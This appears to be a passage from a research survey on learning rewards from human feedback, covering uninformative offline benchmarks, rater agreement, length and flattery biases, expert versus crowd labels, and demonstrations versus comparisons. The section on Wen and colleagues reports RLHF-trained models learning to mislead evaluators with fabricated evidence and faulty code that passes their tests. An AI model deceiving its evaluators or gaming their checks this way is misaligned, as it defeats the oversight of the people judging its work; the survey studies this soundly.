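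The agents in Rescue World were also supposed to avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies, and the two methods received similar ratings on this preference. None of the agents trained without the preference satisfied it perfectly, so the tie is not explained by agents avoiding the zones by accident. The maximum score for avoiding the zones went to 62.5% of the agents with flat rewards and 76.9% of those with hierarchical rewards, so the methods were not both at the ceiling. The researchers point out that a flat reward can express this rule, because the agent's current state shows whether it is carrying anything. The methods may really be about equally good at conveying it.

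### Learners that succeed with any reward

In offline reinforcement learning, a machine learns only from a fixed set of recordings. This is useful for reward learning because people can compare recorded clips without anyone having to run unsafe behaviour on a robot. But the recordings may reveal so much about the task that the reward hardly matters.

Shin and colleagues tested 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. They trained a machine on each dataset with the true rewards, with every reward replaced by zero, and with every reward replaced by the dataset's average. They then calculated how much performance fell without the true reward:

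degradation = (true reward's score − best uninformative score) / (true reward's score − worst uninformative score)

The uninformative scores are those of the zero reward, the constant reward and random behaviour. In a medium-sized maze, for example, the true reward scored 134.6, the constant reward 30.5, the zero reward 34.5 and random behaviour 44.8, so the degradation was (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. Negative results count as zero, and the degradation was zero on six of the 17 datasets.

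The researchers kept five datasets for their later experiments: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, Half-Cheetah with recordings of random movement, and one of three kitchen tasks for a robot arm. The best of these contain recordings of random behaviour or of many different goals. In the mazes, a ball travels between random places, so copying the recordings doesn't teach a machine to stop at any particular goal. Copying is enough to do the task when all the recordings come from an expert.

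The algorithm that Shin and colleagues mainly used gives more weight to recorded actions that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, no action turns out better than expected, so all actions get the same weight and the algorithm only copies the recorded behavior. A constant reward can even help when a run ends if the robot falls over. If every step earns one point, the longest runs earn the most, so the robot learns to stay upright.

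The practical consequence appears when the researchers compare five ways of choosing questions. On the scale below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the true reward's score:

| Dataset | Better of zero and constant reward | Range for the five ways of choosing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | −11 | 44 to 86 |
| U-shaped maze | 13 | 61 to 94 |
| Half-Cheetah, mixed-quality recordings | 95 | 94 to 100 |
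| Half-Cheetah, medium-quality recordings | 97 | 94 to 103 |

All five ways of choosing questions do very well on Half-Cheetah, but a machine with no information about the reward does just as well, so these results are not evidence that any of the five teaches the reward well. Only the mazes show that some ways of choosing questions are much better than others.

The cutoff between useful and useless datasets is partly a matter of judgement. Shin and colleagues required a degradation of more than 20%, but the Half-Cheetah dataset they chose is listed at exactly 20.0%. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, set the cutoff at 25%, which would exclude that dataset on the 2023 figures. The margin for the kitchen task is also hard to check, because its scores are rounded to one decimal place and the true and zero rewards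 both score 0.3.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents from recorded behaviour with wrong rewards, which were zero, random or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On many datasets the agents still did well. With Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling, agents trained with wrong rewards often did better than the recorded behaviour, and sometimes better than agents trained with the true reward.

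Their explanation is that offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions whose consequences the recordings do not show, and that the recordings are often biased towards success. In one example, an agent on a grid should reach a key and avoid lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm favours behaviour it can continue while staying within what the recordings show, so it learns to go to the key whatever the reward is.

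This predicts when the reward should matter, and the results mostly agree. With Hopper and a two-legged walker, wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one when the recordings came from many different policies, which gave agents many ways to keep going. All the Half-Cheetah runs have the same length, so survival doesn't indicate speed, and agents with wrong rewards usually did no better than the recordings. The results also varied by algorithm, as one of the five failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walker, while two others often did well, so a dataset can be too easy for one algorithm but informative for another.

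### What a failure on an easy task proves

Easy tasks are still useful. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compares them to the small tests that programmers run on individual parts of a program. Realistic tasks are slow, and a failure on one can have many causes. Failure on a task with only three states can show that a method lacks some basic ability, because there are few other possible explanations.

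One of their tasks has only two options: keep moving until time runs out, or end the run early. In one version the agent earns a point every step and should keep going, while in the other it loses a point every step and should stop. Two implementations of an algorithm that learns from demonstrations matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. They had a built-in bias towards long runs, which looked like skill when long runs earned points. A third implementation of the same algorithm had the opposite bias.

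The example also shows the limit of the defence. Success on the first version alone would have proved nothing, and failure on the second revealed faults in two implementations but not in the algorithm. Researchers have to check what an easy task requires before blaming a method. In another of these tasks, an agent must make ten correct two-way choices in a row to earn anything, and a random agent does so once in 1,024 attempts. An algorithm that learned from comparisons did worse there than ones that learned from demonstrations, which showed the right path. It probably did worse because it rarely came across that path and so had nothing useful to compare.

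Even very simple tasks can favour different methods. Freire and colleagues also include one that should favour comparisons. The expert starts at the root of a small tree and always goes to the best endpoint, on the right. The learner starts on the left branch and has to choose between two endpoints that the expert never visits. Expert demonstrations can't show which of the two is better, however many there are, but a single comparison could.

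### Making the task informative

The most direct check is a trivial-reward baseline, in which the researcher trains a machine with the same algorithm and data but no information from participants, and reports its score beside the others. If demonstrations score 96, comparisons 95 and a zero reward 94, the study has not tested whether either method conveys what people want. When participants teach their own preferences, a better baseline is one shared reward for everyone. Most people in Sadigh's driving study ended up with similar weights, so a shared reward might have pleased them about as much as a personal one. Researchers can also replace participants' answers with coin flips, which tests the whole process from answers to behaviour.

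The choice of baseline matters. Shin and colleagues look at the best uninformative option, while Li and colleagues propose a score based on the worst of their three wrong rewards:

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − worst score with a wrong reward)

A high estimated bias means that even the worst reward does well. Suppose the best possible score is 100, and a machine scores 95 with zero rewards, 90 with random rewards and 10 with reversed rewards. The estimated bias is 100/(100 − 10), or about 1.1, which suggests that the reward matters a great deal. But a zero reward loses only 5 points, so the scores of two reasonable methods could barely differ. The score from the best uninformative reward is therefore the more useful check for comparing methods.

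A pilot test before the main study can reveal that many participants reach the maximum score. If half of participants would score perfectly, a pilot with five people has an 81% chance of including at least two of them. The researchers can then make the task harder, as long as they don't look at which method is ahead when doing so.

Researchers can also test several levels of difficulty. In Lunar Lander, for example, participants could tune two weights, then four, then eight. If two methods tie with two weights, differ with four and both fail with eight, the ceiling is at two weights and the floor is at eight. If they tie at every level, including those with middling scores, they are probably about equally good. But a change meant to make a task harder may not do so. When Freire and colleagues added irrelevant measurements to a small grid, an algorithm that learned from comparisons did better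 on average with 50 than with 5, and worse again with 500. They suspect that some randomness kept it exploring.

Researchers can report scores throughout learning instead of relying on one end point. In the invented example, averaging the scores from 0 to 100 answers gives about 90 for method A and 80 for method B, although their final scores are almost the same. This average, the area under the learning curve, still depends on where the curve ends. Over 1,000 answers, it would be 99 for A and 98 for B. A plot of the whole curve lets readers compare the methods at the number of answers their own users are likely to give.

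## Judging text: reading load, length and expertise

People can watch two simulated drives in a few seconds, but they have to read two texts before comparing them. They may not notice a factual error without checking, and unlike a drive, a well-written text can persuade them that it is right. Two studies of text may therefore reach different conclusions about comparisons because one used longer answers or raters who knew less about the subject.

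### Time to read

Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose the better of two long answers to a hard question, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Most of the time went on reading and thinking, so marking passages added only 9%. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, which turned each comparison into about ten training pairs. How efficient a kind of feedback seems may therefore depend on whether researchers count answers or hours.

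Reading can also remove the speed advantage that comparisons have over ratings elsewhere. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image. Comparisons were not significantly faster, probably because they involved about twice as much reading. The paper contrasts this with art evaluation, where a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10.

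People may also read less carefully when there is more to read. Annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared answers to coding questions on seven dimensions, from the point of view of an imagined user. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several said that they skimmed especially long answers and relied on rules of thumb. Having to understand code and imagine someone else's needs added to the burden.

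### What agreement between raters shows

Researchers often check the quality of comparisons by measuring how often raters agree. In the 2020 study *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. On one subset, labelers agreed with the study's researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers think much of the noise arose because the comparisons were difficult and subjective.

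Slips and differences in taste can produce the same rate of agreement. Suppose each labeler picks the better summary with probability p, and their slips are independent. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If labelers make errors independently, 72% agreement implies that each is right about 83% of the time. The majority of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with another equally reliable person 78% of the time. If instead people split evenly on 56% of the pairs because their tastes differ, and all agree on the rest, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would agree with another person no more often than a single labeler would.

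Taking the majority choice of three labelers on a subset of the data raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. This is close to what we would expect if labelers made mistakes independently, so a large part of the disagreement probably did not come from differences in taste.

High agreement among raters cannot rule out an error they all share. If they all mistake a long summary for a thorough one, they will agree but be wrong. Researchers need tasks with known answers to detect such errors.

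### Three minutes for a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks of this kind. In the first, evaluators saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), a question, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for the answer it had picked. The 35 evaluators, all native English speakers experienced in reading and question-answering, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would have taken 15 minutes.

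In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers compared judgments of a model's outputs before and after RLHF. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a reward learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other using a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check programs.

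| | Wrong judgments, before RLHF | Wrong judgments, after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from untimed judges | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF made evaluators approve the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but barely made the outputs more correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF. If the reward is correctness, the Boltzmann model cannot describe this with any β ≥ 0, because even at β = 0 it predicts that people are right half the time. An algorithm that learned from these judgments would tend to assign higher reward to wrong answers.

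Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could still pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

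The experiment's design partly explains the programming result, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing simple tests and the evaluators also relied on simple tests. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, since that reward came from ordinary users' choices. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF itself, seem to be responsible. Both models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

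The researchers never varied the time limit, so their results do not show how much of the problem comes from hurried reading. The questions were answerable, since people without a time limit had determined the correct answers, but this doesn't show that extra time protects a reader from a misleading argument. An experimenter could test this by giving different evaluators 3, 10 and 30 minutes. If RLHF no longer raised the error rate at 30 minutes, reading load would be the main cause, but if it still did, the arguments would be persuading even careful readers.

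### More content or more words

A reader comparing two texts may choose the longer one because it contains more of what they need, or because they take length as a sign of quality. These reasons are hard to separate in ordinary comparisons because longer texts usually do contain more.

The models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* learned to write longer summaries than the human-written ones, although the researchers had restricted the human-written summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens. To find out how much this helped, they fitted a logistic regression to people's choices. It works with log odds, the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B:

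log odds of picking A = q + c × ln(length of A / length of B)

Here q is the advantage of A's source, and c is the effect of length. Suppose people pick a model's summaries over human-written ones 70% of the time, and the model's summaries average 44 tokens against 33. The log odds of 70% are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. When both summaries come from the same source, q is zero, so those pairs show the effect of length alone. If one summary in such a pair is a third longer and people pick it 56% of the time, the extra length adds ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, to the log odds. Subtracting this from 0.85 leaves 0.61, which means people would pick the model's summaries 65% of the time at equal length.

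These numbers are invented, but the actual result was similar. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the models' summaries by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time.

The answer can depend heavily on how the researcher adjusts for length. On news articles, labelers gave the article's first three sentences an average quality score of 6.23 out of 7, and the human-written summary 5.54. The copied sentences averaged 475 characters and the human summaries 314. Among the copied sentences, each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.34 points higher. At that rate, shortening them by 161 characters to match the human summaries would lower their score by 0.55 points to 5.68, the figure the researchers report.

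They could also have lengthened the human summaries. Among those, each extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of only 0.14 points, so adding 161 characters would raise their score to 5.77. The first adjustment reduces the original gap of 0.69 points to 0.14, and the second reduces it to 0.46. Length therefore explains either four fifths or one third of the gap, depending on which text the researcher adjusts.

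Researchers can instead control for length before people make their judgments. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers imagined that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and chose the one that used its budget better. In *RPC-Bench* (2026), which uses questions about research papers, annotators compared only the three answers to each question that were closest in length. The first approach works only if people can ignore length. The second avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how people would choose between a short answer and a long one.

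None of these controls can separate a preference for content from the use of a shortcut. If a summary is better because it includes an important fact that takes ten words to state, adjusting for length may remove part of a real advantage.

### Padding, lists and flattery

To separate content from style, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add one feature, then rewrote the new version to remove it. This gave them two rewritten answers meant to differ only in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

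People slightly disliked the features on average. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for the choices of a reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people prefer). Across the reward models tested, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The conflict was smallest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. Language models acting as judges picked the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

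The reward models may have exaggerated mild tendencies in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that cannot judge the content well can still predict many of these choices from the formatting. According to Wen and colleagues, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that a language model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes produced long answers of lower quality. Raters may therefore be blamed for a bias that the algorithm has magnified.

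People in the 2025 experiment also had good conditions for resisting shortcuts. In the studies of four of the five features, each person made at most three judgments and had to justify every choice in writing. Someone who has to judge forty pairs of long answers may rely more on length. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also made it easier to notice.

The rewriting also sometimes changed the content. In their example of added length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains details about jogging for 30 minutes a day and about stress hormones. A reader might have preferred the longer version for those details rather than for its length.

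### Copied sentences and confident answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of raters using a shortcut. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 60,000 human choices between summaries, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the original, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

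Copying has an advantage, because a sentence copied from an article usually remains true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. They had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They did not think this explained why labelers preferred copies to human-written summaries, and suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text, which is quick. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labelers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

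Later evidence partly supports the labelers' preference for copied text. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, several of the same researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. In 13 cases the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article.

On Reddit posts, however, the two groups of labelers disagreed about copying. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In the later study, labelers with more training and feedback rated such copies poorly. The researchers had also filtered the posts, so training may not explain the whole change, but raters can clearly judge copying differently on the same kind of text.

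Confidence can mislead raters in a similar way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, especially in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68.

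Inattention is an unlikely cause, because annotators in the initial study passed more than 97% of the attention checks. But the researchers acted as their own experts, and they acknowledge that this was not strictly unbiased. Independent fact-checkers who did not know the hypothesis would have given a better estimate of how many errors the crowd workers missed.

A superficial sign of quality can also be accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, so a reader who trusted complex language would have judged accuracy better than one who ignored it. Such signs could become less reliable once a developer trains a model to win approval, because the model may learn to produce them without improving its answers.

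### Crowd workers and specialists

Specialists can check an answer's content, so they may be less swayed by its style. In an early comparison, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu and colleagues, 2023), experts in seven fields judged answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. When both answers were human-written, the experts picked the one with more upvotes 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Upvotes come from readers who choose what to read and can see how others have voted, so the result doesn't show how experts compare with paid crowd workers.

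The experts also compared human answers with a model's. They preferred the model's answer 61.8% of the time on average, but 90% in economics and law and only 24.4% in history. A researcher who tested only history would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only law. Each field had only one to three experts, so the difference could reflect the individuals as well as the subject.

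Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, made a more direct comparison by reanalysing MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged the same 10,461 pairs of language-model answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' verdict (one answer, the other or a tie) differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these, and on 9.2% the two groups preferred opposite answers.

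Chance could produce much of the apparent difference in standards between experts and crowd workers in these figures. Suppose all four people have the same standards and are equally reliable. Each gives the correct verdict with probability 2/3 and each of the other two verdicts with probability 1/6. Any two people then agree half the time, because (2/3)² + 2 × (1/6)² = 1/2. On items where the experts agree with each other and the crowd workers do too, the two groups still differ 20% of the time and name opposite winners up to 10% of the time.

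This is close to what Jha found, though the calculation treats every item as equally hard. If some items are much easier than others, chance would produce less disagreement among the unanimous cases, and a real difference between experts and crowd workers would have to explain the rest. Researchers could test for such a difference with the same data by checking whether experts agree with each other more often than with crowd workers.

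Three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, which is some further evidence of a difference between the two groups. Jha first attributed this gap to noise in the labels but withdrew that explanation because the gap was smallest for the most consistent judges.

Both groups' labels put the six models in the same order, because many individual differences cancel out when averaged. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change place if there were ten. A reward-learning algorithm trains on the individual judgments, so it might still learn different rewards from the two groups.

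The gap between experts and other raters may be larger for some skills. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers and experts judged replies in supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts found the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The chance that at least one person dissents rises with the number of people asked, so the 48% figure doesn't mean that crowd workers were wrong half the time.

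Researchers also have to check that their experts have the expertise they claim. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowd workers 69.0%. Local students with training in the language scored 80.8%, although English was not their first language. Researchers who relied on people's own descriptions would have concluded that expertise makes no difference.

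### When the model knows more than the rater

A lay reader can tell whether an answer is clear, polite and relevant. If they cannot check the facts, their vote reflects these qualities and how plausible the facts sound. A consistent reader may still choose the wrong answer every time, like the gridworld participants who were consistent because they had a wrong belief about roadblocks.

Adding raters, the usual remedy for noisy labels, helps only if each one is more likely to be right than wrong. In the first version of Wen's question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF. If each evaluator independently had this chance of accepting any wrong answer, the majority of three evaluators would accept 37%. After RLHF, evaluators accepted 65.1%, and on the same assumption the majority of three would accept 72%, so adding raters would make the result worse.

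Researchers can ask raters to look for specific errors instead of judging the whole answer. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) argues that an overall preference does not reveal individual errors. In that study, specialists in seven fields marked the faulty passages. Asking about errors is less useful when raters lack expertise in the subject, since Hosking's crowd workers were asked directly about factual errors and still missed more of them in assertive answers.

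### Are these faults or facts about raters?

Someone might object that a study should capture these tendencies rather than remove them. Most people who use language models are not specialists, and many are in a hurry. If these users like lists and a confident tone, a researcher who trains raters to ignore both will measure researchers' preferences instead of users'.

This objection is a good one when the tendency is a lasting taste. People in the 2025 experiment preferred lists even when they had to explain their choices. Disagreement between raters can also carry information about the text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers classified 280 texts using written definitions. Two randomly drawn labels for the same text differed 24% of the time for the texts on which language models agreed most, and 38% of the time for those on which the models agreed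 least. The workers were therefore not just clicking at random, although classifying texts is a different task from judging which is better. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) also studies disagreement among experts rather than treating it as an error to remove.

The objection fails when the tendency is a mistake by the rater's own standards. Wen's evaluators were trying to find the correct answer and earned more when they did, so approving a wrong answer did not mean they preferred wrong answers. One test is whether people would keep their choice if they had more time or knew what they had missed. In the 2020 summarization study, the researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. This suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked something, though people may also give way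 in a discussion without changing their minds.

An experimenter could show ordinary raters some of the same pairs again, with more time and a specialist's list of errors. Votes that changed would indicate mistakes, and the rest would be better evidence of taste. The experimenter would also have to repeat some pairs without any new information, because people change some answers anyway. If labelers' slips were independent between viewings, the 72% agreement in the summarization study would imply that they would change 28% of their answers on a second look.

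Some of the limits on raters come from the study's design. Wen and colleagues chose the three-minute limit, and a user with an important question may take much longer. A user who runs a faulty program may also discover that it doesn't work, whereas a rater who approved it has already moved on to the next one. A study that claims to represent ordinary users would have to match the time they spend and what they can check, as well as their lack of expertise.

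## Writing examples or comparing answers: text studies

People comparing two texts can say only which is better, even if they dislike both. Someone who wants a model to write emails in their own style can instead demonstrate that style by writing an email. They can revise it until it is right, and they avoid the awkward controls that spoil demonstrations on a robot arm. But writing can take much longer than choosing, depending on the task.

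### The cost of writing and the cost of choosing

Short texts are quick to judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute on average to judge a model's responses in a conversation. They took about five times as long to explain their reasons aloud afterwards.

Long texts take more time to compare. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) encouraged annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of research reports and flagged pairs finished in under 3 minutes. At least three annotators judged each pair, so if they followed this advice, one majority verdict took 30 to 45 minutes of combined work.

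But the cost of writing rises even faster. The writer of a research report has to find sources, plan the argument and check the facts, while a judge reads two finished reports. The writer of an ordinary email already knows what to say and how they like to say it, and may have hundreds of suitable examples in their sent folder. The writing times in this table are invented:

| | Time per comparison | Time to write one example | Comparisons possible in that time |
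|---|---|---|---|
| Email already sent | 1 minute | 0 | 0 |
| New email | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Research report | 12.5 minutes | 16 hours | 77 |

Writing a new email is worth the time only if it improves the model at least as much as 10 comparisons would. For a new report, the threshold is 77 comparisons. An old email is worth using even if it improves the model only slightly, because it's already written.

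### What a model can learn from one example

A good demonstration rules out many alternatives at once, and a language model can use more of this information than most robots can. The model has already learned from text how people write, so an example only has to show which of many familiar styles the person wants.

Suppose a model is used to infer from someone's email whether they prefer a terse style or a warm one, and each word is on average 5% more likely under their true style. After 150 words, the odds in favour of the true style have risen by a factor of 1.05¹⁵⁰, or about 1,500. This overstates the effect, because neighbouring words are not independent evidence, but it shows how small clues add up. The calculation works only if the model already has the probability of each word in each style.

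The robot in the DemPref study had no such knowledge, so a few movements in one layout were not enough to determine how much each of its three features mattered.

An example of writing can also be ambiguous. A polite email to a professor doesn't show whether the writer is always polite or is polite only to professors. It does show how long the writer wants such an email to be. When someone compares two texts, however, a general preference for longer ones could affect their choice.

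### Turning examples into comparisons

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method called DITTO that trains a language model on fewer than ten examples from one person. It works as follows:

1. Train the model briefly to imitate the examples.
2. Have the model write several drafts for each of the same tasks.
3. Treat every example as better than every draft, and newer drafts as better than older ones.
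4. Train the model to favour the better text in each pair, then return to step 2.

With ten drafts for each of four examples, one round produces 40 example-draft pairs without the person having to judge any of them. Mehta and Losey's algorithm for robot arms did something similar, using randomly altered movements instead of drafts.

DITTO does not train a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation, in which the language model's own probabilities define the reward. Apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a task:

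reward of a text = α × ln(its probability under the model in training / its probability under the reference model)

The reference model is the model before these updates, and α sets how strongly the reward responds to changes in probability. Training makes the Boltzmann choice model, with β at 1, assign a high probability to the better text. If α is 1 and training has made an example ten times as likely and a draft half as likely, the odds of choosing the example over the draft are 20 to 1.

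The method assumes that the person's example is always better than the model's draft. This is reasonable for someone's own email style, but less so for a research report, which the model may write better than the person can. Step 3 also assumes that the drafts improve with each round. Shaikh and colleagues found that they generally did, although results dipped slightly in the second round. When the model generated all its drafts at the start instead of producing new ones during training, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

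### Sixteen people and their emails

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO with 16 people, many of them PhD students with experience of prompting language models. Each person named four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two example emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. The researchers then used the other two tasks to compare five methods of producing an email. Participants chose between pairs of emails without knowing which method had produced each one.

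There were 320 choices in total, and each method appeared in 128 of them:

| Method | Model | Choices won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 88 | 68.8% |
| Imitation training on the examples | Mistral 7B | 71 | 55.5% |
| Examples placed in the prompt | GPT-4 | 66 | 51.6% |
| Participant's own written prompt | GPT-4 | 60 | 46.9% |
| Task description only | GPT-4 | 35 | 27.3% |

DITTO did significantly better than every other method. Three of the methods used the same four examples, yet their win rates differed by 17 percentage points, so the algorithm mattered a great deal. With GPT-4, examples did only 5 points better than written prompts. The study is therefore strong evidence for DITTO but weaker evidence that examples convey more than instructions do. The study also tested 2023 models, and newer ones may make better use of examples in a prompt.

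The researchers also tested the methods on the writing of 20 authors, with seven training samples from each. GPT-4 judged which output sounded more like the author. These are the win rates of three of the seven methods:

| | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Imitation training | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Examples in GPT-4's prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |

DITTO had the highest average on both kinds of text. Imitation training was 7 points behind prompting on emails and blog posts but 20 points ahead on news articles. This reversal may depend partly on whose writing the researchers sampled, because the two sets had different authors, and on emails and blog posts the win rate of imitation training ranged from 18% for one author to 86% for another.

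These scores measure how closely text resembles an author's writing, not whether the author would prefer it. As with driving, people who write rambling emails may want a model to write concise ones. The study with 16 people avoids this problem because participants chose the emails they preferred.

### Four examples against 500 comparisons

To test demonstrations against comparisons, one of the researchers wrote four examples and judged 500 pairs of outputs from Mistral. Training on the 500 comparisons alone brought the model no closer to DITTO's performance with four examples. Comparisons helped when the researchers first trained the model on the examples and then drew the output pairs from that trained model, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 comparisons.

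At just under a minute each, 500 comparisons would take about eight hours. The four emails would take that long only if each took two hours. Even at 20 seconds each, 500 comparisons of emails would take nearly three hours.

The source of the pairs explains much of this result. If neither draft sounds like the person, choosing the better one reveals little about their style. An algorithm that found more informative pairs might have needed far fewer answers. The test also involved only one person, who had helped develop DITTO, and the researchers scored it on 20 pairs of outputs. They call it a preliminary approximation, so 500 is not a reliable figure for converting between examples and comparisons.

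### Thousands of comparisons from forty people

An earlier and more influential study seems to favour comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the imitation model further using a reward learned from these rankings. Labelers preferred the resulting model to the one trained only on example answers 73.4% of the time.

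The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which requires less reading than judging each pair separately. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and judging those separately would mean reading 72 answers. But the pairs are not independent, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties provides at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could provide. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

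The result shows that adding comparisons to demonstrations helped, but not that comparisons are a better use of contractors' time, because the final model was trained on both kinds of data and the model it beat was trained only on demonstrations. A fairer test would have compared the final model with one trained on more demonstrations, collected in the same total number of contractor hours.

### Why the results do not conflict

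DITTO learns one person's style, while InstructGPT was meant to give answers that most people would find good. Labelers largely agreed on what makes an answer good. In one of Ouyang's experiments, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Pooling comparisons from many people therefore works well for general quality, but it cannot teach a model that one user hates exclamation marks. Collecting more labels would not close the gap between that user and the average labeler, which is similar to the own-behaviour gap in driving.

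The amount of data also differs, since a company can pay for tens of thousands of rankings, while one user may give up after a few dozen answers. For DITTO, most of the benefit of extra examples came early: compared with a single example, three improved the win rate by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%. Once demonstrations cover 13,000 prompts, one more probably adds little, but labelers comparing answers can still choose ones that are better than any they would have written.

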